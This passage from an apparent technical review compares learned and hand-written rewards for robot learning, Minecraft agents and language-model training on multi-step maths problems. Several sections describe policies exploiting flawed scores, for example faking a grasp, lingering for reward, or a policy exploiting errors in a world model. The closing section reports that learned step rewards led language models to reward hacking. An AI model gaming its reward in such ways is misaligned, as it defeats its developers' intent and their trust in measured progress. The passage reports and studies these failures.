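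To test the score, the researchers took 180 unseen demonstrations and made a reordered version of each. RoboLongR gave the correct version a higher average score in 90% of the pairs, compared with 55% for ReWiND, the progress model that learns from rewound video. Reordering lowered the score by an average of 0.40 with RoboLongR and 0.04 with ReWiND. Replacing a stage with the same stage from another demonstration lowered RoboLongR's score by only 0.05, so the cuts alone do not explain the 0.40 drop.

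ReWiND's low figure is unsurprising because it never trained on reordered videos, while some of the test swaps were the same kind that RoboLongR trained on. The two models did about equally well on rewound videos, which both had trained on. The test therefore shows that a network can learn to detect reordering from artificial examples, but it doesn't measure how well the network detects prerequisites that a real robot has skipped.

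The policy results are more informative. For each of 18 long simulated tasks, a policy first cloned 20 demonstrations and then practised for 200,000 steps. None of these tasks had appeared in the first phase of reward training. Nine tasks, such as putting an item in a drawer, had strong prerequisites, and the other nine, such as setting a table, had a mostly flexible order. The table gives the average success rates.

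| Method | All tasks | Strong prerequisites | Flexible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 7.8% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Practice with only a final reward | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| Practice with ReWiND's score | 22.6% | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| Practice with RoboLongR's score | 31.8% | 37.8% | 25.9% |

RoboLongR's lead over ReWiND was 14.2 percentage points on tasks with strong prerequisites and 4.2 on the others (calculated before rounding). We would expect this pattern if the score helped with prerequisites. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the two groups of tasks also require different movements.

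Removing the swapped segments from training lowered the overall success rate to 24.3%, the largest drop from removing any component. Removing the memory lowered it to 28.9%. A version without swapped segments that instead learned to predict the current stage, with a penalty for moving back to an earlier one, reached only 20.1%. The penalty doesn't help much here because a robot that skips a step moves to a later stage.

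On a physical robot, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials over four tasks, compared with 10 of 40 for ReWiND. The judge watched the videos without knowing which method was used. On the drawer task, the robot stored the object in 7 of 10 trials with RoboLongR and 2 of 10 with ReWiND. The 95% confidence intervals for the two methods overlap on each task, but not when all 40 trials are combined.

### False orders

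Swapping segments sometimes produces a demonstration that is still a valid way to do the task. If an expert put a plate on the table and then a cup, the swapped version puts the cup down first and scores zero from then on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training can penalise valid alternative orders, as well as recoveries from a mistake.

Their ranking test suggests that this happened. The test used 180 demonstrations, ten from each task, so 90 came from tasks with a mostly flexible order. RoboLongR ranked 162 pairs as intended. Even if those included all 90 pairs with strong prerequisites, it must also have scored the original version higher in at least 72 of the 90 flexible pairs. Some of these swaps may have been physically impossible, for example because a cut fell in the middle of a grasp. But the test counts a lower score for the reordered version as correct even when the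 new order would have worked.

Despite these penalties, RoboLongR beat ReWiND on all nine flexible tasks. The policies had cloned demonstrations before they practised, so they probably started with an order that the score accepted. A task where the robot had to work around a blocked item would better test how much damage the penalties do.

An incorrectly inferred order matters less when the score is used as a potential. Suppose the potential is 0 for the cup alone, 1 for the plate alone, and 2 for both. A robot that puts the cup down first gets no shaping reward, but it gets 0.99 × 2 − 0 = 1.98 when it adds the plate, so the credit arrives one sub-goal late. In weighted cloning, the program would give little weight to the cup's placement, and a policy might never learn to start with the cup.

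The usual remedy is a partial order or demonstrations in several orders. Alternatively, because Grana takes the list of stages as an input, a program could use the same model to score each moment under every valid order and keep the highest score. Cao and colleagues report about 0.16 seconds per query on a fast processor, so scoring the 120 orders of five items would take about 19 seconds per moment. The highest of 120 imperfect estimates would also tend to be too high, which would give the robot more errors to exploit.

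### Habits and causal confusion

The score can also reward something experts did for no good reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studied this problem in cloned policies and found that giving a policy more information can make it worse.

Suppose the robot's camera images include a lamp that is lit whenever the gripper is closed. In a demonstration of 250 steps, the expert closes the gripper once and opens it once. A policy that keeps the gripper closed when the lamp is lit and open when it isn't will match the expert on all but two steps, or 99.2% of the time. When this policy controls the robot, the lamp is off at the start, so the gripper never closes. A policy trained without the lamp in its input has to learn when to close the gripper based on the position of the handle, which is harder but works.

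More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the lamp predicts the expert's action equally well in all of them. De Haan and colleagues intervene instead. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), their procedure trains policies for many different assumptions about which inputs matter, then runs targeted tests to find the right assumption. Besides the recordings, these tests require either practice in the environment or questions to an expert.

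Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use a less demanding kind of intervention: they vary the state in which a demonstration starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the policy. In the lamp example, one could start some demonstrations with the lamp lit and the gripper open. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influenced the expert. However, the method requires a separate variable for each feature of the scene, which camera images do not provide, and they tested it only on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a two-jointed arm.

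Learning a reward instead of a policy does not avoid the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a study of rewards learned from people's comparisons of robot behaviour. On all three tasks, the learned reward depended on features that merely accompanied good behaviour, even after large numbers of comparisons. This is compatible with the theoretical result that unlimited comparisons determine the reward, because that result assumes the comparisons cover everything that can happen. If the gripper rises above the cabinet in every good clip and no bad one, it is impossible to tell from the comparisons whether raising it matters.

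In the drawer task, the consequences depend on how much the habit adds to the score. If raising the gripper takes the score from 0.6 to 0.8, a robot with no other reward may raise its gripper and stay there. With a correct final reward, it would eventually learn to skip this movement. The easiest fix would probably be to add a single demonstration without the habit, but somebody first has to notice that the movement is only a habit.

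### Misread stages in unfamiliar states

A robot that practises gets into many situations that no expert would. For example, Paul and colleagues' ball-maze learner got stuck in the outermost ring when the program did not check for unfamiliar states.

Schroeder and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing perceived with true success. Perceived success is the model's highest progress estimate in a rollout, averaged over rollouts. True success is the same measure based on the simulator's reward. If both are low, the score gave the robot too little guidance. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has learned to exploit the score.

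In the paper that introduces SOLE-R1, robots trained from scratch on 40 tasks, with no demonstrations and a model's score as the only reward. SOLE-R1 writes a short description of what has changed at each step before it gives a score. Robots trained with it reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for the Gemini models. With GPT-5 and Gemini, robots failed mainly because they exploited the score, while with SOLE-R1 they failed mostly because the score gave weak guidance.

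The researchers also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure to a main cause.

| Main cause of the wrong score | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Unclear view of an object's state | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for closeness or alignment | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
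| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

A typical false success came from mistaking an object near the gripper for one in its grasp. A robot can learn to make an object look grasped without picking it up. Newer general-purpose models may make fewer such errors. In tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra identified the current stage of a toy-car assembly 87% of the time with no training on the task. Most of SOLE-R1's tasks were short, such as opening a window or pressing a button, so its results are better evidence about misread scenes than about wrong divisions of a long task.

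Training on failures appears to be an effective remedy. SOLE-R1's training data include simulated demonstrations into which the researchers inserted random actions. When they left these out and trained only on expert videos, exploitation increased substantially. Some of the expert videos were partly reversed, but this did not make up for the lack of realistic failures.

Scoring more cautiously weakens the reward signal. SOLE-R1 tends to give a low score when the view doesn't show whether the robot has grasped an object, which makes a failed grasp less likely to earn a high score. But the robot then also gets little credit for a real grasp, and it may hover near the object or tap the handle repeatedly without learning what to do next.

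Another remedy is to withhold the reward when the model's confidence is low. *RARM* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) divides one successful demonstration into short overlapping clips, each with a progress value based on its position. During practice, a network finds the clip that best matches the robot's latest movements. The robot gets a reward of 1 only if the match is good enough and the clip is further along than any it has matched so far. *RARM* sets the match threshold by comparing the demonstration with itself.

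With the threshold, the failed attempt in one pair of cloth-folding rollouts earned half as much reward as the successful one. Without it, the failed attempt earned 1.89 times as much as the successful one. But when Yang and colleagues made the threshold too strict, it also blocked rewards for real progress, and the policy did worse.

An unreliable score can be worse than none. In one experiment, a physical robot practised passing an object from one hand to the other for 90 rollouts. It then succeeded in 14 of 30 trials when trained with only a reward for success, 5 of 30 with Robometer's score and 23 of 30 with RARM's.

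A confidence threshold does not prevent missed prerequisites, because closing an empty drawer can look much like closing a full one. Suppose the demonstration has 30 clips, ten for each stage. A robot that opens and closes the empty drawer could match 20 of them with high confidence and collect two thirds of the reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty with repeated stages, where similar views occur at different points in the task. They also gave the robot a signal for real success in their simulations, which makes this kind of error less dangerous.

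When a score depends on a list of stages, choosing the wrong stage can matter more than misjudging progress within the right one. Without training on the toy car task, Grana picked the right stage 69% of the time, and its typical error was 1.4 stages. When it used GPT-6 Astra's choice of stage instead, the error fell to 0.5 stages. Fifteen labelled recordings of the task raised Grana's own accuracy to 95% and lowered its error to 0.4 stages.

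### Unnoticed loss of progress

A robot that drops an object may be further from its goal than it was a minute earlier. A model that has learned to equate progress with elapsed time can still give a higher score after the drop. If this score is used as a potential, it rewards the action that caused the drop.

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, point out that when a robot drops the cup it is moving to a shelf, it is hard to say how much progress is left but easy to say that there was more just before the drop. They train a progress model on such comparisons. Annotators mark when a robot stalls, loses progress or recovers, along with a moment before the event for comparison. Successful recordings without such events get ordinary time labels.

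For a loss followed by a recovery, the penalty during training is

[p − min(p_before, p_after) + m]²

if the expression in brackets is positive, and zero otherwise. Here p is the score during the loss, p_before and p_after are the scores before it and after the recovery, and m is a margin. If the scores are 0.60 before and 0.65 after, and the margin is 0.1, any score up to 0.50 during the loss is acceptable. A score of 0.62 brings a penalty of 0.12² = 0.0144.

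The comparisons do not work by themselves. A model trained further on comparisons alone met the required relation in 59% of test recordings in which the robot lost progress and never recovered. But its scores varied by only 0.002 within a typical rollout, so they gave the robot almost no guidance. Combining comparisons with time labels kept the variation at about 0.5, but the model still met the relation in only 54% of these recordings, compared with 42% for time labels alone.

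The improvement still helped the robots. On four long simulated tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 36.7% with both kinds of label and 19.6% with time labels alone. Adding judgements of whole attempts, as Robometer does, gave 19.4%.

Nie and colleagues then added the score as a potential to a final reward on 40 simulated tasks in four groups, and compared it with other progress models. The table gives success rates after the same amount of practice.

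| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| With Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| With Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Robometer's score helped on two groups of tasks but lowered success by about ten percentage points on the "Goal" tasks. A poor score can therefore do harm in practice even when there is also a final reward. The shaping theorem describes the best policy, but training ended long before it was guaranteed to find that policy.

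Half an hour of training on a physical robot with Event2Reward gave an average success rate of 60.0% on three insertion tasks, compared with 23.3% with the final reward alone and 37.8% with Robometer.

Adapting the model to a new task takes little work. Nie and colleagues used five successful and five flawed attempts per task, and marking the events took about a minute. The initial training took much more work. It started with about 20,000 hours of video, then used recordings selected from about 100,000 robot attempts, all of which people inspected. A language model also marked the events, and on one set of 8,146 recordings its label for the main type of event matched people's labels 88% of the time.

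Poor scores appear to do less harm in weighted cloning. Cao and colleagues weighted recordings of two assembly tasks using SARM2's scores, which had larger errors than Grana's on both tasks. The resulting policies succeeded in 4 of 12 trials on the aeroplane and 5 of 12 on the toy car, compared with 5 of 12 on each without weighting. With so few trials, the poor scores may not have reduced success at all.

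### Checking the score against outcomes

A score that is too high is easiest to notice when the rollout ends in failure, and RoboLongR checks for this automatically. If a robot fails the same task three times in a row, and its score exceeded 0.65 at some point in each attempt, RoboLongR takes one training step that pushes all the scores in those attempts towards zero. Without this correction, the average success rate fell from 31.8% to 28.4%.

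The correction is crude because a failure does not show where the score went wrong. If the robot opened the drawer properly and then closed it empty, the correction also reduces the credit for opening the drawer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that repeated corrections can make the score drift.

The correction also never triggers when a robot lingers at a moderate score. Holding 0.5 for 500 steps is worth 49.7 in the earlier example, compared with 26.8 for finishing in 100 steps with an evenly rising score. The program already has a success-or-failure result for each attempt, so it could give a final reward and use the score as a potential. This would remove the incentive to linger, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

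Corrections made between rollouts come too late for a robot that is already at work. Zhang and colleagues list uses for progress models beyond training, including monitoring and recovery from failure. In *Reasoning on Call* (2026), a small model based on Robometer tracks progress on the current sub-goal and proposes the next one. The system calls a larger reasoning model when progress looks abnormal, at critical moments of contact, or when the small model signals a move to the next sub-goal. The larger model can then repair the execution or revise the plan.

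Calling the larger model only occasionally saves a lot of time. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra took about 42 seconds per progress estimate, which is far too slow for every step. But the system depends on the smaller model calling the larger one at the right time. With an empty drawer, progress may look normal, so the request to move on is the best opportunity to catch the error. If the larger model checks before the robot closes the drawer, the camera can still show that it is empty.

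## Hand-written and learned rewards on the same tasks

Researchers have to train the same robot on the same task with both a hand-written and a learned reward to find out what a designer gains or loses by learning the reward. Few studies do this, and in most of those that do, a person still specifies the sub-goals.

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) made an early comparison using a robotic hand with many joints. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning could partly solve tasks such as hammering a nail, but only after laborious reward shaping. Demonstrations made the shaping unnecessary. The policy first learned to imitate them, then kept using them while it practised. The continued use mattered because a policy that can't yet pick up the hammer gains little from a demonstration of hitting the nail.

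### A reusable reward from stage indicators

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) learns a dense reward from *stage indicators*, short functions that check a condition, such as whether the gripper is holding a handle. With the indicators alone, a designer can give the robot k points per step while it is in stage k, a "semi-sparse reward" in the paper's terms. This reward is higher in later stages but gives no guidance within a stage.

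DrS adds that guidance with one classifier per stage, called a discriminator. Discriminator k learns to distinguish rollouts that got beyond stage k from rollouts that did not. The reward for arriving in state s′ at stage k is

R(s′) = k + α tanh(Dₖ(s′))

where Dₖ is the discriminator's output and α is 1/3. In the drawer task, the robot would get at most 0.33 per step while the drawer is closed and empty, 0.67 to 1.33 once it is open, 1.67 to 2.33 once the object is inside, and 3 when the task is complete. Any α below 1/2 keeps these ranges apart.

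The robot receives this reward at every step, so it receives more total reward by finishing than by lingering only if the rollout continues after success. The same is true of the hand-written staged reward for the drawer.

Once the learner in adversarial imitation matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for both and is useless for training another robot. DrS trains its discriminators to separate successes from failures, which stay different however good the policy gets, so the discriminators remain informative. Demonstrations are optional in DrS and count as successes.

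Mu and colleagues learned a reward on one set of simulated objects, froze it, and used it to train new policies on other objects.

| Task family | Objects for learning the reward | New objects | Learned reward against hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 74 | About 1,600 | Comparable |
| Turn a faucet | 10 | 50 | Comparable |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 | Apparently worse |

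The last entry is an inference, since Mu and colleagues claim parity only for the first two families. The learned reward beat the semi-sparse reward on all three families. Two other reward-learning methods never produced a success.

The cabinet door is also where a learned reward saves the most work. The hand-written version has over 100 lines of code, about ten terms and more than 20 settings, and the makers of the simulator reportedly spent over a month on it. DrS needed two indicators, which took seven lines. (The simulator already had a test for success.)

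However, the comparison counts the training on new objects but not the earlier training that produced the learned reward. It also leaves out the training of the policy that generated the 100 to 200 demonstrations per family.

Dividing the task into stages mattered more than the exact choice of stages. On pick and place, merging three stages into two slowed learning, and using only one made the reward useless on new objects. Counting the object as placed within 10 cm of the goal instead of 2.5 cm made little difference, as long as the condition for final success stayed the same. Adding up the outputs of all the discriminators worked much worse than using only the current stage's output.

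Mu and colleagues still had to choose the stages themselves. They report that ChatGPT suggested very similar ones. Using its suggestions would save little time here but might help on longer tasks.

### Learning the reward during practice

López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning*, adapt this reward to robots that see through cameras. Their system, DEMO3, learns the reward and the policy at the same time and uses the demonstrations in three ways:

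- It clones them to get a starting policy.
- It uses them, together with the robot's own attempts, to train a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions. The robot then plans its actions with this model.
- It trains the stage discriminators on the same mixture, half of which initially comes from demonstrations.

The cloned policy chooses nearly all actions at first, and the planner takes over completely after 20,000 steps.

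DEMO3 also changes how the discriminators learn from setbacks. DrS labels a whole rollout by the highest stage it reached. If a robot opens the drawer, closes it empty and stops, DrS still labels the closing movement as part of a rollout that passed the first stage. DEMO3 labels each moment by the highest stage the rollout reaches from then on, so the moments after the drawer closes count as failures.

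The tests covered 16 simulated tasks, each with a budget of 100,000 or 500,000 steps. Ten tasks used five demonstrations, and the others used 10 to 100. The table gives the average final success rates.

| Group of tasks | DEMO3 | MoDem | LaNE | TD-MPC2 | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, robot arm (5 tasks) | 76.4% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Meta-World (5 tasks) | 78.0% | 71.4% | 7.7% | 16.0% | 18.0% |
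| ManiSkill, humanoid (2 tasks) | 92.0% | 41.7% | 3.5% | 16.7% | 24.0% |
| Robosuite (4 tasks) | 87.5% | 25.3% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 31.0% |

The abstract claims 40% better data efficiency on average and 70% on particularly difficult tasks. (The conclusion calls the 40% a gain in performance, which is a different measure.)

MoDem and LaNE also learn from demonstrations, while TD-MPC2, the planning method inside DEMO3, does not. The paper doesn't state whether these baselines received the stage rewards, and it lists neither MoDem nor LaNE as a multi-stage method, so some of DEMO3's lead could come from information the others lacked. Missing stage rewards can't explain the Robosuite results, because those tasks had only one stage. LaNE did slightly better than DEMO3 on them, with the help of a pre-trained image network.

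Removing parts of DEMO3 gives a cleaner comparison. On the five robot-arm tasks in ManiSkill, cloning and the repeated use of demonstrations accounted for a considerable part of the gain. The learned reward helped mainly on the longer tasks, especially when there were few demonstrations. In cube stacking and peg insertion with five demonstrations, only the full system made real progress.

López Escoriza and colleagues also trained DEMO3 on these two tasks with a dense reward in place of the learned one. DEMO3 learned fastest with the dense reward, but it was nearly as fast with the learned reward when the task was divided into two stages. This is good evidence that a few stage indicators can replace most of a dense reward.

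López Escoriza and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that designers can do without dense rewards altogether, because the demonstrations came from a policy trained on dense rewards and exact object positions. For each task, they also used the smallest number of demonstrations that let the best method solve it. They did not test human demonstrations or physical robots.

### Sub-goals named by people

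Naming a sub-goal is easier than writing a reward and requires no skill at operating a robot. Okudo and Yamada asked ten people, half of them computer science students, to click on two sub-goals in each of two navigation tasks, crossing four connected rooms and steering a ball around obstacles. Five other people described in writing how they would teach a robot arm to pick up a box and move it. All five gave the same two sub-goals, reaching the box and then grasping it.

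The researchers turned these answers into the sub-goal count described earlier and used that count as a potential. They compared it with the same potential based on random sub-goals, with a potential that was high only at the sub-goals, and with no shaping. The table gives the average training time to reach a certain standard.

| Task and standard | Human sub-goals | Random sub-goals | High only at sub-goals | No shaping |
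|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, within 50 steps | 35.9 episodes | 37.7 | 376 | 53.9 |
| Ball, within 1,000 steps | 63.7 episodes | 72.4 | 92.0 | 101 |
| Robot arm, 60% success | 75.1 epochs | 175 | 189 | 110 |

Human sub-goals did best in every row, but their advantage over random sub-goals was statistically significant only for the robot arm, and their advantage over no shaping was significant only for the ball.

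Random sub-goals worked surprisingly well in the rooms task because about 65% of them lay on an optimal route, compared with about 20% in the ball task and none in the robot arm task. People's knowledge therefore helped most where random sub-goals were least likely to be useful, which is probably also true of long tasks.

Okudo and Yamada assume that naming sub-goals is easier than giving demonstrations, but they did not compare the two. The potential also needed tuning, and a poorly chosen size could slow learning considerably.

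### A diamond in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, players dig up materials and craft them into tools. Getting a diamond takes many steps, and the rules of the game fix much of their order. The player cuts logs, turns them into planks and sticks, builds a crafting table and makes a wooden pickaxe. The player uses it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. A furnace turns the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which the player needs to mine a diamond.

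These orders are necessary in the sense used in planning research, so a reward that follows them excludes no solution. But crafting uses up earlier items, so the sub-goals are serialisable only if each is defined as having obtained an item at some point, rather than currently having it.

The MineRL competition for learning agents rewarded milestones by hand:

| Item | Reward | Item | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
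| Log | 1 | Furnace | 32 |
| Planks | 2 | Stone pickaxe | 32 |
| Stick | 4 | Iron ore | 64 |
| Crafting table | 4 | Iron ingot | 128 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | Iron pickaxe | 256 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | Diamond | 1,024 |

In the standard version, the agent received the reward for each type of item only once per episode. A second version rewarded every copy, so collecting 1,024 logs earned as much reward as collecting one diamond.

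### Sub-goals from players' inventories

*Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2020) extracted the milestones from recordings of human players. Its program, ForgER, lists items in the order they appear in a player's inventory and merges repeats. The chain from one recording begins with 6 logs, 24 planks, a crafting table and 4 sticks. Each entry becomes a sub-goal with its own policy and a small reward for getting the item.

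Finding stages in the game is much easier than in a video of a robot, because the game records exactly when each sub-goal is complete. The quantities are less certain, since another player might collect 10 logs before making anything.

Each policy first learns from the recordings and then practises in the game. At first, all the training examples come from the expert, but the expert's share falls steadily to zero, which Skrynnik and colleagues call forgetting. Forgetting helps because the expert's actions never quite match the ones available to the program. People made the recordings with smooth mouse movements, while the program can only choose from a short list of fixed ones.

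The comparison covers three programs, each run for 1,000 episodes: the best competition entry, retrained without the original time limits; ForgER with the extracted chain; and ForgER++, which uses a chain modified with rules of thumb. The table gives the number of episodes in which each program got an item.

| Item | Competition entry | ForgER | ForgER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 859 | 882 | 867 |
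| Stone pickaxe | 642 | 698 | 751 |
| Iron ore | 96 | 109 | 231 |
| Furnace | 19 | 48 | 98 |
| Iron ingot | 19 | 48 | 98 |
| Iron pickaxe | 12 | 43 | 83 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Modifying the chain raised the number of iron pickaxes from 43 to 83. The automatically extracted sub-goals were therefore not the best ones, even though the game has strict rules and the record of the inventory was perfect.

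The results also show that the order of milestones is only partly fixed. All three programs found iron ore in many episodes where they never built a furnace, although most lists of milestones put the furnace first. A player can build the furnace before or after finding ore, as long as it is ready for smelting.

The last step, mining a diamond, remained by far the hardest. ForgER++ succeeded in only 1 of the 83 episodes in which it had the right pickaxe. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, and a reward for finding one doesn't indicate where to dig.

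### Cloning, milestones and imagined practice

OpenAI's VPT (2022) used far more human data. A network learned from about 2,000 hours of recorded play to infer a player's key presses and mouse movements from video. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of video from the web, which a policy was trained to imitate. Reinforcement learning then refined the policy, using hand-set rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, the policy found diamonds in about 20% of episodes.

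A policy trained from scratch learned almost nothing from the same rewards. Random play with a keyboard and mouse is very unlikely to produce even the early items, so the milestone rewards alone were too sparse to learn from.

DreamerV3 (2023) found diamonds without any human recordings. It got one point for each of 12 milestones and learned by practising inside a world model trained on its own experience. It had a budget of 100 million steps, about 58 days of play. Its controls were simpler than VPT's, with single commands for crafting, and its developers made blocks break faster. Diamonds remained rare, but its success shows that milestones can be enough when the learning method and the controls suit them.

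Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed practice in the game altogether. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learns in three steps:

1. A world model learns to predict video of the game. Only a small part of the video needs to come with the player's actions.
2. The system learns from recordings to copy the players' actions and predict rewards for several different tasks.
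3. The policy practises inside the world model and improves according to the predicted rewards, with a penalty for straying far from the cloned policy.

The separate tasks largely serve as sub-goals. Obtaining a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a reward of 1 that many actions away is discounted to about 10⁻²⁶, while one 300 actions away is discounted only to 0.41.

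The design also guards against a form of causal confusion. The policy receives the current task as an input, but the world model does not. If the world model also received the task, it might learn from the recordings that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find one, whatever the player does.

Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds purely from offline data, and that it did substantially better than the version of VPT without practice while using 100 times less data. Getting any diamonds is easier than getting them reliably. Offline learning is also inherently risky because the policy can exploit errors in the world model and the predicted rewards, with no attempts in the real game to correct them.

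| System | Human recordings | Reward | Practice in the game | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForgER++ | Yes, with inventories | One small reward per item, in a modified chain | Yes, for each sub-goal | 1 in 1,000 episodes |
| VPT with practice | About 70,000 hours of web video | Hand-set, for items up to a diamond pickaxe | About 1.4 million episodes | About 20% of episodes |
| DreamerV3 | None | One point per milestone | 100 million steps | Rare |
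| Dreamer 4 | 100 times less than VPT | Learned from recordings labelled with tasks and rewards | None | Some, as the first offline agent |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods because their test conditions differed. ForgER++ and DreamerV3 could read their inventories and craft with a single command, while VPT and Dreamer 4 had to use the mouse and keyboard, working from the image. Episode lengths also differed. None of these experiments changed only the source of the reward, so they can't show whether learned milestones are better than hand-written ones. The comparison between ForgER and ForgER++ is the closest to a controlled test, and in it human changes to the chain helped.

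### Costs and conditions

The table compares three ways to get a dense reward. The middle column is based on DrS and DEMO3, and the column after it is based on the progress models described earlier, such as SARM by Chen and colleagues. The last column shows where experiments have compared a hand-written reward with a learned one on the same task.

| Cost or condition | Hand-written dense reward | Learned from stage indicators | Progress model trained on video | Controlled comparison |
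|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering time | Over a month for the cabinet door | A few lines of code per task, plus choosing the stages | A list of stages, if any, and some thresholds | None, only the estimate for the cabinet door |
| Demonstrations | None | Optional in DrS, 5 to 100 per task in DEMO3 | From one for a new task to several hundred, after any pre-training | None that weighs recording time against writing time |
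| Annotation | None | None if the program can check each stage | Often stage boundaries, and sometimes setbacks | None |
| Access to the state | Usually exact positions | Enough to check each stage | Camera images, sometimes with joint positions | None that varies only this |
| Interaction | Fastest on two DEMO3 tasks | Nearly as fast on those tasks, but DrS also needs practice to learn the reward | Depends on the task and the quality of the score | Yes, for stage indicators |
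| Surpassing the expert | Possible, as the reward ignores the expert | Possible, as success determines the highest reward | Possible with practice, harder with weighted cloning | None |
| Transfer to new tasks | The code works if the same measurements are available | Worked on new objects in the same task family | Often needs new stages or recordings | Yes, for DrS on new objects, but not for different tasks |

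## Step rewards and worked solutions in language-model training

Researchers face the same choice of rewards when they train language models on multi-step problems. Suppose a problem asks how many notebooks Ann bought if pens cost $3, notebooks cost $5, and she bought eight items for $30. The language model is the policy, the state is the problem plus the text so far, and an action is the next word or line. A worked solution is a demonstration, a score for each line is an intermediate reward, and a check that the answer is 3 is the final reward.

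### Three kinds of training

*Supervised fine-tuning* is behaviour cloning for text. Training on a problem and its worked solution raises the probability the model assigns to each successive word of the solution.

A *process reward model* is a second network that scores each step of a solution. It learns from solutions whose steps people or programs have labelled as right or wrong. Developers can use its scores as intermediate rewards, or have the policy write many solutions and keep the one with the best scores.

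An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. A program can compare the answer with a known correct one, or a network called an outcome reward model can learn to predict whether the answer is right. Either way, a solution with bad reasoning can get the full reward. For example, a solution might wrongly divide $30 by eight items to get 3.75, then round down to the correct answer of 3 notebooks.

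### Early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared these methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems much like Ann's. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps. The outcome reward model needed no annotators because a program could check the answers. In the test, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and the final answer was either the most common one or one chosen using a reward model.

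| Training of the policy | How the program chose | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
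| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then practice with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then practice with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Worked solutions greatly improved the reasoning but made little difference to the answers. After fine-tuning, the choice of reward model mattered little. The figures for wrong steps are imprecise because they come from 200 problems per method and the annotators often disagreed. The 4.4% figure would be 0.6% if both annotators had to object, and 8.3% if one objection were enough.

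The outcome reward model's scores agreed better with human labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to GSM8K.

About six months later, Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 step labels, roughly 80 times as many as in the earlier study. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, and process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision. Step labels may therefore matter more on harder problems, although the two studies also differed in their models and amounts of data.

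### Why DeepSeek-R1 set step rewards aside

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite approach in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's first model, R1-Zero, skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions because the developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format. Fixed rules checked its answers to maths problems, and a compiler ran its programs on test cases.

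For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compared each one with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is the solution's reward, and A determines how much more or less likely training makes that solution. If four of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format, A is 1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every word in a solution gets the same A, so a good line in a wrong solution becomes less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group about how to get the right answer.

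Unlike the robot, R1-Zero usually succeeded at least some of the time, because the pre-trained model could already solve some hard problems. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The developers had also tried process reward models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the original report's reasons for dropping them:

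- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned step reward leads to reward hacking, and retraining it complicates the whole process.

A solution to Ann's problem might begin with "she probably bought more pens than notebooks". This guess is correct, but nothing before it shows that, and it is unclear whether it counts as a step.

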